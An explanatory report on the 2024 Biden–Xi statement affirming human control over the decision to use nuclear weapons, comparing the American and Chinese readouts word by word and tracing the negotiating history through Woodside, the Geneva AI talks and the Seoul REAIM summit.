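# The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons

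## What happened in Lima, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that human beings, not artificial intelligence (AI), should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is a single sentence, which in the White House account says that both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial reported at the time that a separate Chinese government summary made the same point.

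Biden and Xi met at a hotel during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, a yearly gathering of leaders from around the Pacific. It was their third meeting in person as presidents, after Bali in 2022 and Woodside, California, in 2023. It was also their last while Biden held office, because Donald Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier and would take over in January. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The two men had much to discuss besides nuclear weapons. Xi attacked US export controls on advanced technology. Biden complained about Chinese support for Russia's defence industry and about the North Korean troops who had gone to fight for Russia.

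NPR reported that China had never made such a statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He said both were nuclear powers and leaders in AI, and called human control "a good place to start".

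The written record of the Lima meeting is a pair of readouts, each a government's own published summary. Each government's officials choose what goes into their readout and how to phrase it, and the other side does not sign it. Some sentences in the American readout report what "the two leaders" affirmed, while others report only what Biden underscored or condemned. The American readout also omits the four "red lines" Xi set out for the United States, which the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) lists as Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development.

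The evidence that the United States and China agreed in Lima is that each separately reported the same thing in writing. They did not issue a joint statement, which is a single text that governments agree on and issue together, sometimes with signatures. They had issued one on nuclear war in January 2022, when their leaders and those of Russia, Britain and France declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still cites that declaration with approval.

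### From warning to launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a chain of events, and people and machines share the work at nearly every link. The chain runs through a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform the leader and carry out or withhold a nuclear order. American NC3 has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Much more is public about American NC3 than about China's. The fullest recent account is *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists that draws on interviews with former officials.

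If another country fires long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, to the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, and to a command centre in the Pentagon. Teams there assess how likely the attack is to be real. They check whether two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually satellites and ground radars, agree, so that a fault in one kind is not mistaken for an attack. But the radars cannot detect a missile until about ten minutes into its flight, depending on where it was launched.

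Officers may inform the president before then. They normally add increasingly senior people to a conference call until they reach the president, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably go to the president immediately. Military leaders would then describe the threat and the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike plans. The president can pick one, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait.

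If the president orders a strike, the remaining steps are quick. The president proves their identity with a code from a plastic card. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes, and fire. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, submarines need about 15 minutes, and no missile can be called back after launch.

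If the president wants to fire before the incoming missiles land, the whole sequence has to fit inside their flight time. The Congressional Research Service puts that at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical steps leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". The warning may also be false, as several from American systems were during the Cold War. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that one can be very confident in a warning but almost never certain of it.

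Some nuclear decisions would be less rushed. If a conventional war escalated over days, or a president raised the use of nuclear weapons unprompted, officers would have time to ask questions and call in advisers. But most of the command system exists to handle rushed decisions.

Several links in the chain have a human in the loop, meaning that the step cannot be completed until a person acts. For example, five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch only if at least two crews turn their keys. This guards against an accidental or unauthorised launch, but not against one ordered because of a false warning, since the crews check that the order is authentic and have no way to check the warning behind it.

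### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order doesn't require the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule it. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. This arrangement dates back to a 1948 National Security Council decision.

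Outsiders know less about China's nuclear command. In its April 2026 report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes command of the nuclear force as "highly centralized" and says its orders come from the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs the Commission, which is the top military body of party and state. According to a study covered by The Washington Times (2024), a "Supreme Command" under Xi also picks the targets, and the missile force only advises. It is unclear from these sources whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need the other members of the Commission to agree.

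The procedure below that level is a little clearer. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage sequence that analysts have pieced together. It starts with day-to-day readiness and moves through three rising levels of alert, followed by a preparatory order with precise timings and then a formal order from the Commission. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch at the highest alert level, but they may use it only once the formal order arrives.

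According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, the Commission set the basic rules for this tight control in 1967, and Chinese leaders have chosen strict control of the missiles when they had to choose between that and a better chance of the missiles surviving an attack. A promise to keep humans in charge of the decision was therefore consistent with both countries' existing systems.

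### Arsenals, no first use and launch on warning

The United States has a much larger nuclear arsenal than China. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated table, gives 2026 estimates of about 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile and 5,042 in all, counting retired ones that await dismantlement. About 1,770 are deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China has about 620 warheads, of which perhaps 34 are deployed.

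The figure for China is uncertain. China has never published the size of its arsenal, and Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to newly built silos. There is little doubt that the arsenal is growing, however, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Nuclear-armed states differ in readiness as much as in warhead numbers. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide sit on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles. People would have to fetch and fit those warheads before the weapons could be launched, which is a crude but effective form of human control.

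China has a declared policy of no first use, promising never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has made no such promise and keeps its position deliberately ambiguous. American officials question whether China's pledge would hold in a crisis. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. Chinese officials have also privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues nonetheless find little evidence that the Chinese government has departed from the policy.

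Launch on warning is a matter of timing. It means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. Its attraction is that missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a leader who waits may lose them. The United States keeps the option open but does not have to use it. A president can also "ride out" an attack and answer later with the forces that survive, as Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, explains. (Dumbacher, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on the Lima commitment in government.)

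China built its nuclear force to survive an attack and then retaliate. The Pentagon believes China is now moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire before incoming missiles land. It points to hundreds of new silos for quick-firing missiles, a likely total of five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and exercises that rehearse a launch on warning. In one 2021 drill, a battalion was told that an enemy missile would strike in five minutes, and its commander ordered his troops to fire on the spot. It is unclear from the Chinese report whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues do not treat such signs as proof of a new posture, since China may only want to be able to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis. The Chinese government acknowledges only that it is improving early warning and "rapid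 response", which Arms Control Today judged did not confirm the Pentagon's claim.

In principle, a country can combine no first use with launch on warning, because it would launch only after the enemy had fired. But if the sensors are wrong, a government that meant only to retaliate will have struck first. Launch on warning would also give a Chinese leader, who once could have waited for an explosion, the same few minutes to decide as an American president.

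### Why AI comes into it

AI appeals to the armed forces in large part because of those few minutes. Software that spots a launch sooner, sifts intelligence faster or drafts strike options could give a leader more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Secrecy makes it hard to know how far this has gone. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems, and that specialists' working assumption is that it mostly does supporting jobs such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators. One fear is that a government will one day let a machine decide. A less obvious one is that a person will still decide, but based on what a machine has reported or recommended. Dumbacher considers false information entering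 the system the main danger from AI, and names early warning as one area where the military is likely to adopt it. Good data to train an early-warning model would be hard to find because no country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

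## What exactly do the American and Chinese texts say?

The White House put the sentence on nuclear weapons in the middle of a paragraph about AI. The paragraph begins with the two governments' earlier talks on AI and their co-sponsorship of each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly. Building on these, according to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and international cooperation, and promote "AI for good for all". In the next sentence, the Lima statement, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Finally, both leaders stressed the need to consider the potential risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

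The term AI does not appear in the Lima statement itself, so readers have to infer from the sentences on either side that AI is the concern. On its own, the American sentence would also rule out simpler automation, such as a device that fires missiles whenever its sensors register an explosion.

### The Chinese versions

China published several differing accounts of the meeting within a few hours. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' main readout in English. Its version of the Lima statement uses "stressed" where the White House uses "affirmed", but the words after the verb are identical. The rest of the paragraph includes the lines on international cooperation and AI for good but omits any mention of military AI or the risks of AI systems.

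About three and a half hours later, according to the times on its website, the ministry published a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in its spokesperson's name. It sets out the "common understandings" of the meeting, and its paragraph on AI follows the White House text almost clause for clause. This time the ministry used the verb "affirmed", included the risks of AI systems, and joined the nuclear clause to one on taking a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Anyone who compared only the two main readouts would wrongly conclude that China had not endorsed the sentence about military AI.

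That last phrase probably came from China. The Chinese government's *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission to the United Nations on military AI, traces 慎重负责 ("prudent and responsible") to an AI governance initiative that Beijing proposed in 2023. In it, Beijing urged all countries, especially major powers, to take that attitude when developing and using military AI.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in a two-sentence item on the central government's website, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), that the presidents stressed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under "human control, instead of AI". The words "instead of AI" are missing from Xinhua's longer English report, which appears in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, and from both Foreign Ministry texts. They therefore look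 more like an editor's gloss than wording that diplomats had settled. They make the meaning plainer but also narrower, since a crude device that fires in response to an explosion would remove human control without using AI.

The full readout in Chinese, which Han and Yang filed from Lima for Xinhua, runs the whole passage on AI into a single sentence. Its last clause is:

> 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定

A close translation is "should maintain control by humans of the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". The pieces are 应 (should), 维持 (maintain), 由人类控制 (control by humans) and 核武器使用的决定 (the decision on the use of nuclear weapons). The clause has no subject and no reporting verb of its own to match "affirmed" or "stressed". It most naturally depends on 确认 ("affirmed" or "confirmed") earlier in the sentence, which also introduces the lines on cooperation and AI for good. The "stressed" in the ministry's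 English therefore seems to be a translator's choice and matters little.

The Chinese sentence can also be read as "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would imply that such a decision had already been made. The ministry's English version rules out this reading because it refers to control over "the decision".

| Text | Wording on nuclear use | AI named in that clause? | Military AI covered? |
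|---|---|---|---|
| White House, readout | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | No | Yes |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English readout | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | No | No |
| Han and Yang, Chinese readout | 应维持由人类控制 ("should maintain control by humans") | No | No |
| Xinhua, short English item | "human control, instead of AI" | Yes | No |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | No | Yes |

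Official records support the view that there was no joint statement. The White House list of releases for 16 November has only a readout and a transcript of opening remarks for the Xi meeting. The Chinese spokesperson also referred to a readout that "China has released". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints each government's account in turn and calls them "respective readouts".

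The American and Chinese summaries are too alike to have been written independently. The White House uses "address the risks" and "manner", while the Chinese spokesperson uses "deal with risks" and "attitude". Two people translating the same agreed passage would produce differences of about this size. Most likely, officials settled the wording beforehand and each government then published it under its own name.

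### The sentence word by word

To "affirm" something is to state that one believes it. A president who later acted against what he had affirmed would look inconsistent, but he would not have broken a promise. "Agreed to", "committed to" or "pledged" would have made the sentence a promise about future conduct. The Chinese readout uses a verb of that kind elsewhere, where the two presidents "agreed to" keep up communication and strengthen the coordination of economic policy. The American readout does not describe anyone as agreeing to anything.

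"The need to" further weakens the English wording, because a government can affirm a need without promising to meet it. "Will maintain" would have made each government answerable for its own forces. The actual sentence does not assign that responsibility to anyone, and neither does the Chinese, which uses 应 ("should") without a subject.

"Maintain" presupposes that humans already have control. Neither country has to change anything to comply, although a government that later handed the decision to a machine would clearly be going against the sentence. "Ensure" would have been a stronger commitment, because each government would have had to take steps to guarantee human control, such as setting rules or testing systems. China has used that verb elsewhere, in a submission to the United Nations that called for 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensuring that people control the relevant weapon systems". That line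 concerns military AI in general rather than nuclear weapons, but it has a stronger verb and a wider object than anything the two presidents affirmed in Lima.

Neither government has defined "human control". The phrase is a little looser than "a human makes the decision", since one could argue that an officer who can only stop a machine still controls what it decides.

"The decision" is one step in the chain from warning to launch. The phrase does not cover the software that identifies an attack or the systems that carry the launch order. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that two months before the Biden–Xi statement, delegates at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding document on military AI, which China did not endorse. That document called more broadly for human control and involvement in "all actions" critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear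 use, which includes steps before and after the decision itself.

"To use" nuclear weapons most naturally means to fire them, which excludes putting warheads on missiles, raising the level of alert and drawing up target lists in peacetime. The Chinese phrase is slightly broader, because a "decision on the use" of nuclear weapons could also be a decision not to fire them, whereas the English covers only a decision to fire them.

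### Sullivan's account

Sullivan used firmer language in his briefing than the readout did. According to the White House transcript, he told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed" on the need for human control and that the American readout would state this "as an agreement", but the published readout used the verb "affirmed". He said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement, which he described as being about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

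A reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was and whether he could put "a little more meat on the bone". Sullivan answered that one has to start with basic principles and build from there. He did not define human control or name any system that the sentence would forbid.

He saw no imminent risk of a handover to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach a meeting of minds "on basically anything in those spaces". On this account, the sentence matters mainly because the two governments were able to agree on it. If so, its simplicity helped, because a more demanding text would have been harder to agree on.

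Another reporter asked Sullivan whether "nuclear risk reduction", a phrase he had used, meant arms control. Sullivan said that arms control deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers all the practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the Lima statement as risk reduction. He hoped for further steps but said he was not predicting them and that China would have to choose whether to take them. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to more talks or action.

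When asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" and said the incoming administration would make its own decisions.

### What the press made of it

Some news reports stayed close to the text. The Reuters story *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) reported that humans and not AI "should make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons". MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that humans should control any decision to use them. Both name AI where the American sentence does not, which is fair given the paragraph around that sentence. Both also write "agreed", as Sullivan did. But they keep the two most important features of the text, the word "should" and the reference to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

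The Reuters headline is less precise than the story. It refers to humans controlling "nuclear weapons" without mentioning the decision to use them, and control of a weapon could include anything from its guidance to its maintenance.

Bloomberg's story, as carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, departs further from the text, reporting an agreement that neither nation "would turn over control of nuclear weapons" to AI programs. "Would" makes this a promise about conduct, and the promise again concerns control of the weapons rather than the decision to use them. The story attributes the agreement to the White House, but its wording is closer to Sullivan's remark that nobody was about to hand over "the control of nuclear weapons" than to the readout. *USA and China*, from the German technology news site heise online, begins with an almost exact version of the sentence, but its summary line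 states that the two presidents agreed not to give AI control over "nuclear weapons systems".

Nover's headline, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, is the loosest paraphrase. An "AI-powered" nuclear force might well include a missile that steers itself with AI or a radar station that uses AI to tell real launches from false alarms. Neither would conflict with the Lima statement as long as a person decided whether to fire. Nover also wrote that humans would make any decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons. Specialists use that word for placing weapons with operational forces, which the two presidents did not address.

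A headline such as "won't give AI control" describes a firmer commitment than either government made in Lima or has made since. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but had not yet made "formal commitments to renounce such AI applications".

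## How did the two governments arrive at the sentence?

The central phrase of the Lima statement, "maintain human control", was more than two years old when Biden and Xi met. The United States, Britain and France had used it in July 2022 in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of the treaty, which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, meet every few years to review it. In the seventh of the paper's nine points on reducing nuclear risk, the three countries promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons.

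The three governments called this "consistent with long-standing policy", so none of them had to change anything. They did not mention AI. They offered to work with others on points that the whole conference could endorse, which would have included Russia and China. But they opened the paper by condemning Russia's war in Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", which Russia was very unlikely to endorse.

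The United States then tried other ways to get more countries to make the promise. In February 2023 it included a version in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that it invited other countries to endorse. By November it had removed the passage. Bonnie Jenkins, the senior State Department official for arms control, said that many governments had welcomed the passage but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), she said the United States took it out "so that it did not become a stumbling block". By then, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not. Even countries willing to follow an American lead on military AI found the sentence hard to agree on.

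In a June 2023 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states start by notifying one another of missile launches. He suggested this might build momentum for further measures, including keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. Deccan Herald reported the proposal as a White House attempt at a global accord. Sullivan was not optimistic about China, which he said had so far chosen not to join serious arms-control talks.

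The most direct public appeal came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, told reporters, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (The Japan Times, 2024). Like Sullivan, he had all five powers (the P5) in mind. The News International quoted him as saying that such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context".

### Woodside, November 2023

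Before Dean's appeal, Biden and Xi had already met once when a pledge on nuclear AI seemed within reach. Four days before their summit at Woodside on 15 November 2023, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

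Some specialists thought at least the nuclear half of a deal was plausible. Bonnie Glaser, a China expert at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House official, called such a deal "the lowest-hanging fruit".

Others expected less. The US ambassador to APEC said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023) that he "would be shocked" by a pledge. He had heard that there might be a working group on AI, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* made a similar forecast.

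The sceptics were right. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to" address the dangers of advanced AI and make AI safer through talks between the two governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the same result. Neither account connected AI with nuclear weapons. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan called the result a "modest deliverable". He noted that the main Chinese statement was even vaguer, listing AI among several subjects, such as drug control, on which the governments should cooperate.

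The newspaper's sources may have confused an American hope with a finished deal, but there are signs that the two sides had at least begun to discuss a sentence about nuclear weapons. Sullivan later wrote that the Lima statement took "more than a year of negotiation", and if he meant that literally, the negotiation began no later than the Woodside summit. A columnist in The Hill wrote that Biden raised the issue with Xi at Woodside, although the White House readout does not mention it. The best guess is that the Americans wanted the sentence in 2023 and the Chinese were not ready to agree to it.

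### The arms-control talks

On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, in Washington. According to Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, it was the first such meeting in nearly five years. These talks might have been a natural place for a sentence on nuclear weapons.

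The Americans made three proposals for reducing nuclear risk: notifications of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid clashes in space (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). None of these concerned AI. The summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) covers many subjects, from the NPT to chemical weapons and outer space, but AI is not among them either. Kuramitsu reported that a senior US official told Reuters the next day that they wouldn't say "we learned anything new from them".

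At Woodside the leaders agreed to continue working-level consultations on arms control, but the consultations did not continue. In May 2024 Jenkins told a Senate committee that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had given no substantive response to the three proposals. The Chinese Foreign Ministry made the refusal official on 17 July, when its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China had "decided to hold off discussion" on a new round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

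According to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), the United States announced two sales to Taiwan in the month before Lin spoke, one of up to $300 million in spare parts for fighter jets and one of $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the ministry said such sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. The State Department replied that linking the sales to the talks undermined strategic stability. The June sales cannot be the whole explanation, because Jenkins had told the Senate about China's refusal three weeks before the first of them. But Washington had also approved two sales over the winter, worth a total of $375 million.

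Whatever the reason, the arms-control channel had produced one meeting and was closed for the last four months before Lima.

### Geneva, May 2024

The AI talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official at the National Security Council (NSC), which is the president's foreign-policy staff, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, chaired the meeting with them, according to a Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs.

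Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, named agencies that took part. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the foreign affairs, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, although Watson's wording leaves open that the Chinese delegation had other members. The two groups could discuss AI in general, but neither looks like a team sent to negotiate over nuclear command.

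Each side used the meeting partly to complain about the other. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese objected to American restrictions, meaning mainly the export controls on advanced chips, as Bishop had predicted six months earlier. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) that Beijing said its delegates had rebuked Washington. The Chinese also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

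Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the NSC under Biden, gives the harshest account of the meeting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. That is a little unfair if Watson's list is right, since it includes several Chinese agencies that regulate or fund technology. McGuire also uses the story to support his case for tighter export controls. Sullivan gives a kinder account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but adds that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

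It is unclear whether anyone in Geneva discussed nuclear weapons. Liang and Kuramitsu reported that, the day before the talks, a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. After Lima, Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) stated that the talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making". But the columnist in The Hill wrote that at Geneva the Chinese quickly rejected the American position on nuclear launches.

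The columnist's evidence was a remark by Chhabra in June 2024. The Washington Times reported that Chhabra, asked at a conference about the recent talks with China, said the United States did not think autonomous systems "should be getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should sign up to that. GZERO Media cited the same remark when it wrote that the White House had disclosed a Chinese refusal. But the quoted words describe only the American position. They are consistent with China refusing at Geneva, refusing somewhere else, or saying nothing. It is fairly safe to conclude that China had not agreed by the summer of 2024, but much less safe to conclude that it rejected the idea at Geneva.

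Before the Geneva talks, Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, thought that China already shared the American view of human control. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that China might issue an explicit statement after the talks, although Chan thought other nuclear disputes might make it reluctant. No such statement followed the talks.

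### Sullivan in Beijing

With the arms-control talks suspended and the AI talks stalled after one meeting, the busiest remaining channel was between Sullivan and Wang Yi. Wang was China's foreign minister and ran the party's foreign-affairs office, which made him Sullivan's nearest counterpart. The two had been meeting since May 2023 for what Chinese officials called "strategic communication". According to China Daily (2024), their August 2024 meeting in Beijing was the fourth.

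That visit, from 27 to 29 August, was the first to China by a US national security adviser in eight years. Sullivan and Wang talked for more than 11 hours over six sessions, according to CGTN (2024). On the last day Sullivan met Xi. He also met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which issues China's nuclear orders. Watson's list for Geneva includes nobody at that level of the Chinese military.

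The talks produced few public results on AI. Sullivan (2024) told reporters in Beijing that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". CGTN reported an agreement to hold that second round "in due course". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) listed AI safety among the Woodside commitments the two men discussed. McGuire describes Geneva as the only such dialogue, so the second round never took place under Biden.

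The arms-control officials and the AI delegations were no longer meeting, so they probably did not handle the 2024 negotiation of the sentence. The most likely route is the Sullivan–Wang channel, or the aides who worked under the two men and prepared the Lima summit. The channel included the right people, and part of its job was to follow up on what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. But this is an inference. Sullivan does not mention the channel when he writes about the negotiation, and ordinary diplomats could have handled the text through the embassies.

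### The Seoul document

Less than two weeks after Sullivan left Beijing, China passed up a public chance to endorse the principle. On 9 and 10 September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries endorsed. China was among roughly 30 that sent a government representative but did not endorse it, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

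The document's clause on nuclear weapons repeats the three-power pledge of 2022 almost word for word. The text published by REAIM (2024) calls human control of these weapons "especially crucial", but adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition may help explain why Jenkins had trouble with similar language a year earlier. Countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons may dislike a text on how to use them responsibly, though Jenkins did not give this as the reason.

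The nuclear clause takes up half of one paragraph out of twenty in the Seoul document, though the headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes the document sound like a treaty on that one subject. The rest deals with matters such as testing, training, data and legal reviews of military AI. A government could object to any of that, or to the forum, and still accept that people should decide on nuclear use. China had endorsed what Lee calls a modest "call to action" from the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, but Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said the Seoul document took "further concrete steps". China's refusal to sign it is therefore weak evidence of what China thought about human control.

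Sullivan's dates make the refusal look stranger. If the negotiation had begun by November 2023, Chinese diplomats publicly declined to endorse the broad nuclear clause while their colleagues were privately discussing a narrower one with the Americans. The two positions are compatible, but in September 2024 outsiders could see only the public one. Nover still described China as resisting a public declaration up to the Lima meeting.

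### What the participants have said

A reporter in Lima brought up the Seoul document and asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing's stance had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. Another reporter tried again, pointing out that the two sides had obviously negotiated the text ahead of time. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

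He did not dispute the remark about advance negotiation, and the remark is consistent with the close match between the American and Chinese summaries. His answer also implies that the agreement had been at least a possibility at Woodside, since otherwise he would have had little reason to mention that it was missing, though two short sentences are limited evidence for this.

In January 2026, after he had left government, Sullivan wrote that it "took more than a year of negotiation" to get the statement, against Chinese scepticism and with Russia opposed to similar language in multilateral bodies. The arms-control officials met once and the AI delegations met once, so the effort may have consisted of American requests at high-level meetings, with long waits in between. Sullivan also has a reason to stress the difficulty, because the statement is part of his own record. He calls it a "joint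 statement", although the two governments issued separate readouts.

Neither Sullivan nor McGuire says who proposed the text. No comparable account by a Chinese official appears to be public. The evidence suggests that the United States proposed it, since it had been promoting the idea since 2022 and its national security adviser had explicitly called for it in 2023. Sullivan's complaint that the Chinese are sceptical of "US risk-reduction proposals" also suggests this.

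It is harder to establish what changed during the negotiation, because no draft is public. One can only compare the Lima statement with the earlier texts it probably drew on. The words "maintain human control" match the 2022 pledge, while "affirmed the need to" matches the sentence on AI in the Woodside readout. The statement seems to combine the substance of the 2022 pledge with wording that Xi had already accepted. It leaves out the pledge's firmer "will maintain" and its mention of the steps of informing and executing a decision.

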